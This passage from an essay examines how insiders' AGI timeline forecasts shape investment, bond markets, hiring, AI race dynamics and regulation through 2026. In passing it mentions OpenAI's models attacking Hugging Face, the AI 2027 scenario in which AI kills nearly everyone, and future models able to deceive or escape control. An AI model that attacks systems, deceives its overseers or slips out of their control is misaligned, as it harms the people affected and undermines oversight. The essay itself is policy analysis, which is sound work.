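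Specialists may also be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) gave short readings on AI risk to people with at least a year of relevant work or a master's-level understanding of machine learning, and their beliefs did not change significantly. Staff at a rival laboratory have even more information and would probably learn little from a forecast date alone, though they might learn more if a large order for chips came with it.

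An error on the night of the 2018 US congressional elections provided an accidental test of how investors respond to forecasts. At about 8:15 p.m., the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast jumped to a 60% chance that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues note that betting odds on a Republican victory then rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The same partial counts may have misled traders, so the forecast was not necessarily the cause. If it was, investors can act on a trusted forecast within minutes, even when it is wrong. FiveThirtyEight changed its method shortly afterwards, but investors who act on a mistaken forecast of when AGI will arrive could wait years for the correction.

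Averages from large surveys would be a poor guide to these decision-makers even if they reacted like everyone else. One more alarming forecast might persuade a minister who is almost ready to regulate, while a hundred others ignore it. The average effect would be close to zero, even if that minister's law delayed the milestone. Experimenters could still test part of the question by giving professional investors real money to allocate and showing them all the same AI timeline, attributed to a laboratory's chief executive for some and to an academic for others. The difference between the two groups' allocations would show how much investors already discount forecasts from insiders.

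## Investment and hiring: what the records show

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence on how investors respond to AI timelines comes from contracts, company filings and market prices. Researchers can use these records to check each step of the funding channel. In this channel, an insider publishes a forecast, and investors believe it and supply capital. A laboratory spends the capital on computing power and trains a more capable model, and insiders then publish bolder forecasts.

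If every step works, forecasts speed up the progress they predict. But earlier forecasts and higher investment would also appear together if forecasts had no influence, because real improvements in models give insiders good reason to name earlier dates and investors good reason to pay for more chips. The question at each step is therefore whether people acted on the forecast or on the progress behind it.

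### A forecaster who raised a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest case of a forecaster who attracted investment. He worked at OpenAI until 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He then started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund grew to well over $20 billion in about two years, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). Some investors regarded him as an oracle and followed his trades closely.

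Much of that sum was probably profit, not money from people the essay had persuaded. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). If both figures are right, each dollar in the fund in January had grown to about $5.40 by the end of June.

The fund bought shares in companies that supply the AI industry, such as the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous shareholder, not the company. The purchase may raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but this helps pay for chip factories only indirectly. The fund's investments in private companies could have a more direct effect, because young companies often sell new shares to their backers.

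In July 2026 the suppliers' shares fell sharply. Aschenbrenner had bought many of his with borrowed money, and when his lenders demanded cash, he sold that part of the portfolio to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. The shares rose when the news came out, presumably because investors had feared further forced sales. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had returned to the market with a $400 million bet by early August. He rebuilt a substantial AI portfolio before another fall in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. In November he was considering borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He told his investors that the fund's attitude to risk was now "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong,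 never."

Zuckerman and colleagues attribute the fall in AI shares to worries about the industry's huge spending and higher borrowing costs, not to any sign that models had stopped improving, so these losses don't count against his timeline. They are evidence that bold forecasts aren't enough to keep money coming, since they came in the same month that Altman was saying the singularity had begun.

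### Bond prices around new models

Economists have also tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it, and yields fall when more people want to buy. In the usual theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so either belief should reduce demand for bonds and raise yields. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay named after the efficient market hypothesis, argued that low interest rates showed markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years.

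Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their July 2026 revision covers releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Many other events move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number in each year the same. They also corrected for having tested many bonds at once. If releases had no effect, a change as large as the one they found within 15 trading days of a release would occur about 4% of the time. For the change within 30 trading days, the figure is about 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. The periods around the releases also overlap a good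 deal because the releases came so close together, with 16 of the 30 dates in 2025.

To judge whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of progress, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mostly around those 17 releases. Investors therefore seemed to care about the pace of AI, but the theory predicts that news of faster progress should raise yields.

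Taken literally, the simplest model implies that an average release reduced either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (human extinction or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. One would not expect either from news of faster progress. Other economists have suggested that AI's profits go to wealthy people who save much of them in bonds, or that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. In either case, yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth.

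*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones. Across all the releases, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. The technology is much the same in open and closed models, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it rather than to how soon AGI would arrive.

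Even a clear result would not show how much forecasts affect investors, who could react strongly to a released product they can test and ignore a forecast that is only someone's opinion. To measure the effect of forecasts, economists would need many cases where an insider changed a timeline without releasing or demonstrating anything. Any reaction would still be hard to interpret, because investors might guess the insider had seen an impressive unreleased model. In that case, the forecast would mostly bring forward a reaction that the release would have caused a few months later.

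### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

A contract under which an investor pays when a laboratory reaches AGI would be much more direct evidence. In February 2026 The Information reported that Amazon was negotiating such a contract with OpenAI. Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Amazon then announced that it would invest $15 billion, followed by $35 billion.

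GeekWire, a technology news site, examined Amazon's filings and could confirm only half of the report. Amazon had to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI applied for a listing, or within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition was blacked out. Some journalists guessed that the event was AGI. GeekWire took Altman's remark to CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that it was not. But the remark was about deals that stop at AGI, like the one with Microsoft, and does not rule out a payment that AGI would trigger.

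Amazon paid the full $35 billion before OpenAI had listed or met the other condition. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the rest soon afterwards, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, describes the other condition as a major technical breakthrough, which could be an AGI milestone but isn't confirmed as one. The contract also let Amazon buy the shares at any time. People familiar with the deal said Amazon agreed to do so after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which let Amazon sell OpenAI more cloud computing.

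Amazon had commercial reasons to invest in OpenAI that didn't depend on any AI timeline. For $50 billion, it got about 5% of the company and a promise that OpenAI would spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the investment as a way to trade capital for demand for computing power. Amazon presumably expects AI to keep improving, but it could profit from this deal even if AGI were decades away.

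Milestone clauses could also distort forecasts, because a laboratory that gets paid for reaching AGI has a reason to declare it early. That motive can't explain Altman's estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI internally by December 2026, because he gave the estimate in August, after Amazon had paid in full.

Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 it promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. In return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Both laboratories have therefore agreed to spend more with Amazon than it is investing in them.

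### What an insider bets on his own forecast

The heads of AI laboratories also have to act on their own forecasts, because they must reserve data centres, which take a year or two to build, before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that his hunch was that the "country of geniuses" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, though he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two.

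Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could afford to spend a similar amount on computing power. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on a podcast that if he spent that much and revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Fortune (2026) reports that he therefore accepts the risk of having too little computing power to meet demand. He said this meant planning for hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions.

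The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that this was inconsistent. He argued that someone who really expected a country of geniuses within three years would buy far more computing power, and that Amodei's caution made more sense for someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was building roughly what his forecast required. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, and that the amount added would about triple each year after that. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, the cost would reach trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

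Amodei has the stronger argument. A company that buys too little computing power loses some sales, while one that buys far too much goes bankrupt. A sensible manager therefore plans for slower growth than the most likely rate, even if the forecast is sincere. But his answer also means that a published date leads to less investment than the date alone would suggest. If Amodei won't risk Anthropic's survival on his own date, outside investors are unlikely to act on it in full.

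Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that it has committed $542–567 billion to future computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic also has deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns large data centres, and $125.2 billion of leases for data centres of its own. If these are separate from the first figure, the total is about $800 billion, which matches Mowshowitz's estimate.

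Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take about 25 years to spend the $542–567 billion in commitments. Some of the agreements run for as long as 20 years, but Anthropic clearly expects to grow a great deal. Not all of the commitments are firm. InterCapital notes that either side could leave the original SpaceX contract, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice.

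Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $11.6 billion, about twice what it spent on computing. It rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. An investor could decide to finance Anthropic's expansion by extrapolating these sales, without considering AGI. Customers were paying for models that already worked, so it is very hard to attribute the investment to insiders' forecasts.

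Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer companies' beliefs from their spending. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and they calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the investment. Their calculation can show what the companies must believe if they are acting rationally, but not whether that belief came from a forecast, a successful product or fear of a competitor.

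### Borrowed money and circular deals

Companies borrow when revenue and selling shares don't cover the spending. In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England warned about AI companies' growing links to credit markets and to one another.

Shareholders gain if AI does far better than expected, but lenders get back only the loan and the interest. Lenders therefore have little reason to care whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2032, as long as the borrower's revenue comes in before its debts fall due. The movements in bond yields described above would also make little difference to borrowing costs. A yield 0.1 percentage points lower saves $1 million a year on each $1 billion of debt.

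Anthropic's prospectus describes the kind of links between companies that worry the Bank. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Its suppliers may also finance its infrastructure, with up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The laboratory reports $10 billion of new investment and the chip maker reports $10 billion of new sales. An outside investor could mistake these for two independent signs of confidence in AI, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The laboratory can still use the chips to train a better model, so a circular deal like this can bring a milestone nearer. But if the laboratory fails, the chip maker loses both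 its investment and a customer.

The step from capital to computing power has the best evidence of any in the funding channel, because companies sign contracts for computing power and state the amounts. However, carriers also laid real cable during the fibre boom, and the traffic they were counting on did not arrive.

### How much time the money buys

A simple calculation suggests how far extra computing power could bring forward a milestone. Suppose that the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, and that each doubling adds the same amount of capability. If investors double a laboratory's budget and keep it at twice what it would otherwise have been, the laboratory will stay one doubling ahead of its previous path and reach each later milestone half a year sooner.

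In general, multiplying the budget by m makes a milestone arrive log m / log g years earlier, where g is the factor by which computing power would grow each year without the extra money.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Budget × 1.4 | Budget × 2 | Budget × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6 months | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 4 months | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold | 3 months | 6 months | 1.7 years |

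Amodei estimates that the industry's computing power triples each year, which matches the middle row. On the podcast, he gave the example of a laboratory that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half to serve customers. Moving another $20 billion to training would give it 1.4 times as much computing power for training, a gain of about four months by this formula. He thought the money might be better spent elsewhere, for instance on hiring better engineers.

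The calculation makes several assumptions that favour a large effect. It assumes the laboratory can buy twice as many chips with twice the money, but if factories are already at full capacity, the extra money will raise prices or take chips from a competitor. It also assumes the milestone requires only computing power. If researchers still lack an important idea, more chips may not bring the milestone forward. And because data centres take a year or two to build, money that arrives today can't do much to speed up a milestone due next year.

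Better algorithms would also reduce the time gained by doubling the budget. If each year they tripled what laboratories could get from a chip, fourfold annual growth in computing power would amount to twelvefold growth overall. Doubling the budget would then gain a little over three months.

But the estimate could be far too low, because the formula assumes that the yearly growth would happen anyway, and forecasts may be part of the reason investors keep paying for it. A milestone that needs 256 times today's computing power would take four years to reach if computing power grew fourfold each year, and eight years if it doubled each year. If investors would finance only the doubling without insiders' forecasts, then the forecasts bring the milestone forward by four years rather than the estimated six months.

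Forecasts would therefore tend to move the date by months if they cause a single increase in spending, and by years if they sustain its growth. Nobody has separated their effect on growth from the effect of sales. Anthropic's figures suggest that sales alone could now sustain much of the growth. Forecasts probably mattered most in the early 2020s, when laboratories had far less to sell and investors had to rely more on what insiders told them about the future.

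Better models certainly lead to bolder forecasts, but this needn't involve exaggeration. Hassabis moved his dates closer during 2026, when models improved quickly. A forecaster with no interest in raising money should have done the same if progress was faster than expected.

### The radiologists who were still needed

Forecasts also affect which jobs people train for and whom employers hire. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was working part-time for Google at the time.

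Some medical students took such forecasts seriously. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 322 students. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off it. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 484 students, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

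Demand for radiologists nevertheless grew. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's speech, according to Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Besides analyzing images, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

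It is unclear whether Hinton's forecast reduced the number of radiologists. The surveys recorded what students said but did not track what they went on to do. The record number of training places reflects hospitals' demand for trainees rather than students' interest in the field. High pay could result from an ageing population that needs more scans, or from a shortage that the forecast helped to cause by deterring students.

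A shortage might then give hospitals more reason to buy AI systems and help Hinton's forecast come true, though later than he expected. In the meantime, patients would wait longer for their results. A mistaken forecast about a profession therefore does harm even if people follow it only partly, because training a specialist takes many years and a hospital can't quickly replace the students who chose other fields.

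### Jobs cut before AI could do them

Employers can act on forecasts much faster than students can. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. Of these, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Another 39% had made smaller cuts in anticipation, and 29% were hiring fewer people than usual.

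Executives have reasons to exaggerate how much AI is reducing their workforces, since investors may prefer to hear that a company is preparing for AI than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. In June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff that AI would reduce its corporate workforce over the next few years. That October Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts. Many people connected the cuts to his earlier statement, but Jassy then said that they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and that the reason was the company's culture. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, less than 5% of the total.

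There is also evidence that AI was already replacing some work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to show that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. They attribute this to what AI can already do. But employers who only expected AI to take over junior work soon would also stop hiring juniors first, because that is easier than dismissing experienced staff. Payroll records alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

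Forecasts of job losses are easier to fulfil than forecasts of capability, because employers can act on them. If enough employers believe Amodei's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, many of those jobs will disappear even if models don't improve at all, but employers' belief won't make a model pass a test of Nobel-level research. Job losses alone therefore wouldn't prove that Amodei was right about AI.

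Employers who cut back on staff too early may have to reverse the decision. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring in late 2023 and said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered service quality, and the company began recruiting people for that work again.

### Computer science students and star researchers

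Fewer young people are now choosing computer science, at least in the United States. In a survey by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025, 62% of university computing departments reported lower undergraduate enrolment than the year before. Students had heard many predictions that AI would soon write most software. But they could also see that recent graduates were struggling to find work, partly because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. No one has measured how many would have chosen the subject without the forecasts.

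Most students who started in 2025 will graduate in 2029, so their choices can't affect a milestone due before then. If the insiders are right, a shortage of new engineers in 2029 will hardly matter because AI will be doing much of the work. Otherwise, laboratories will still need engineers and will find fewer of them, which would slow progress and make the forecast slightly more wrong.

Laboratories are paying very large sums for the few people who know how to train the best models. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received such offers. Neither man was neutral, because they were competing for the same researchers.

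Some of the people who accept such pay certainly expect AGI soon, but offering it can make sense even for a laboratory that doesn't believe its own timelines. At the rate of the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends more than $22 billion a year on computing power. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1% less would save it over $220 million a year. The pay may also do little to bring a milestone forward. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, the field as a whole moves faster only if the researcher is more productive in the new job or if the money attracts talented people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

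## Racing and regulation: how governments and laboratories have responded

Racing and regulation depend on far fewer people than funding and hiring do. A handful of laboratories and two or three governments could change the date of AGI by themselves, and each of them watches the others. A forecast that AGI is near can lead them to speed up or to be more cautious.

Spending six more weeks on safety work would hardly affect a laboratory's chance of building AGI first if AGI is ten years away, because the lead will probably change hands many times before then. But if AGI is one year away and the nearest rival is two months behind, those six weeks would use up most of the laboratory's lead and could let the rival build it first.

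A near date also strengthens the case for slowing down, because nobody can leave the precautions until later, and the time gained is more useful than it would have been earlier. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them.

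### A model in which knowledge makes the race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The teams also feel varying degrees of enmity, and at full enmity a team dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

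Suppose two teams have full enmity, and both know that one is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level just under 0.3 and still be sure of winning, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. With a lead of only 0.05, the chance of disaster would be about 95%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Choosing a lower level would make a team more likely to win but would also make its victory more likely to end in disaster, and at 0.5 these effects balance. If both teams know both capabilities,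 the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

If a laboratory forecasts AGI within two years, rivals who believe the forecast learn something about how far along the laboratory thinks it is.

Each team in this model makes a single choice, so the model can't show the effect of a nearer date. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with a set number of development steps. Safe teams spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When a team can win in a few steps, those that ignore safety win and leave society worse off, because the prize is large compared with anything a team earns along the way. In a long race this is less of a problem, and society may sometimes gain by encouraging risk. A timeline is roughly a prediction of the number of steps left,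 so a laboratory that wrongly believes in a near date could cut safety as if the race were short.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes unsafe choices to being behind, which suggests that a leader's confident forecast could make trailing teams more reckless.

All of this assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. So far, AI laboratories have released similar models within months of one another and sold them at the same time. The assumption would be more realistic if the first laboratory to automate AI research could use its lead to pull further ahead, as many insiders now expect.

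### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Sean O hEigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. When one country's leaders describe AI as a contest they must win, leaders elsewhere fear being left behind and have less reason to cooperate. They may then start to race, making the original claim self-fulfilling.

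Supporters of racing often reply that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If so, talk makes little difference, because both would race anyway. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view and argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than they look.

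The disagreement depends on what each side expects to happen if both hold back. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gave illustrative figures. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance would fall by 20 points. If everyone slowed down, the chance would be 95%. A laboratory that broke an agreement to slow down would lower its own chance from 95% to 80%, so it would prefer to keep the agreement as long as the others did. The laboratories are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, but they lack assurance that the others would keep the agreement.

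The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if a laboratory or government wants to win enough to accept the extra 15 percentage points of risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. A forecast of a near date therefore encourages people to race if they mainly fear a rival's victory, but to seek an agreement if they mainly fear an outcome that is bad for everyone.

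*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that secrecy about capabilities could make teams more careful. But secrecy would also prevent teams from checking whether others were keeping an agreement, and without such checks the laboratories in the example above would have no reason to trust one another.

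### Timelines in government

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The recommendation gave no date, but a government has little reason to race for something it thinks is decades away. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had forecast that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and made the same comparison. He may have influenced the commission, but its job is to study competition with China, so it could have reached the idea without him.

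Insiders have also given timelines directly to the government. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines. In the same submission, Anthropic used this forecast to argue for both more caution and faster construction, asking for security testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027.

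*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The introduction cites predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years, which helped to make the story credible. The story has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing because China is close behind, and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading laboratory slows down and people keep control.

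Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending anything. To correct a misunderstanding, they added a note in November 2025 saying that they had thought 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. These views are consistent because the most likely year may still have a probability well below 50%.

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*. When Douthat asked whether the government would pause AI if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, which warns about racing, the same reasoning leads to disaster.

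President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and in February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *AI 2027* was published in April, so we cannot conclude that it caused the government to race. As with the missile gap, officials may cite a forecast to support a policy they already wanted. Stronger evidence that a forecast caused a policy would be, for example, an official who changed position after reading it and before other events could explain the change.

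Such evidence is especially hard to find for 2026, because so much else was happening. That summer, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In September, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Trump had rejected calls for more AI regulation, arguing that existing law was enough. Trump also announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, and wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS." But in the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, recommends safety steps similar to some of Anthropic's.

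Support for the bills before Congress is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three of them, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as ways to restrain China. A legislator could vote for them to help America win, or because restraining China would make it less risky for America to slow down. A vote in favour would not show which reason the legislator had, let alone whether a timeline had persuaded them.

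### From a staff petition to a delayed training run

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They began by writing that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

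The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This could be valuable in the example with the 95% chance, since laboratories that would slow down together first need to know that the others are willing.

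A week later the AI Futures Project suggested starting with American rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that these would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and would have less advanced technology to steal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that AI must advance more slowly. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the second was the attack on Hugging Face. He also forecast what a more capable swarm of agents could do within a year, but by his own account he changed his position mostly because of events that had already happened rather than anyone's timeline.

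Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

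Other leaders were divided. Altman had argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, but by September he was echoing Amodei's call, according to Hong. OpenAI also halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns that autumn, according to the title of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down before Amodei's essay, according to Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, in a comment on the July statement. Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, then launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later, which is consistent with sincerely wanting everyone to slow down but refusing to fall behind if they don't.

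Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI, told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that AI leaders who spread such fears must have "ulterior reasons". He suggested that they wanted relief from existing laws. Huang has a financial interest in dismissing these fears, because Nvidia earns more when laboratories build faster. His accusation also fits badly with Amodei's stated position. Amodei wrote in November that AI regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that complying with it should not protect them from lawsuits. He could still have other commercial motives, such as wanting rules that would be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

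On November 30 Amodei published the second part of his essay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers thieves would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

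If Anthropic gave up six weeks of a narrow lead, it acted more cautiously than the race models predict. But Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The company had already sold its shares by then, so the delay could have helped the sale only if investors had heard about it earlier.

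Some critics thought the delay was real but far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's effort to stay in the lead encourages other companies to race, which may outweigh the good example it sets on safety. Supporters of pacing also disagree about what it involves. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described a "fragile consensus" in favour of the idea among people who did not know how to carry it out.

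### How much time the measures would gain

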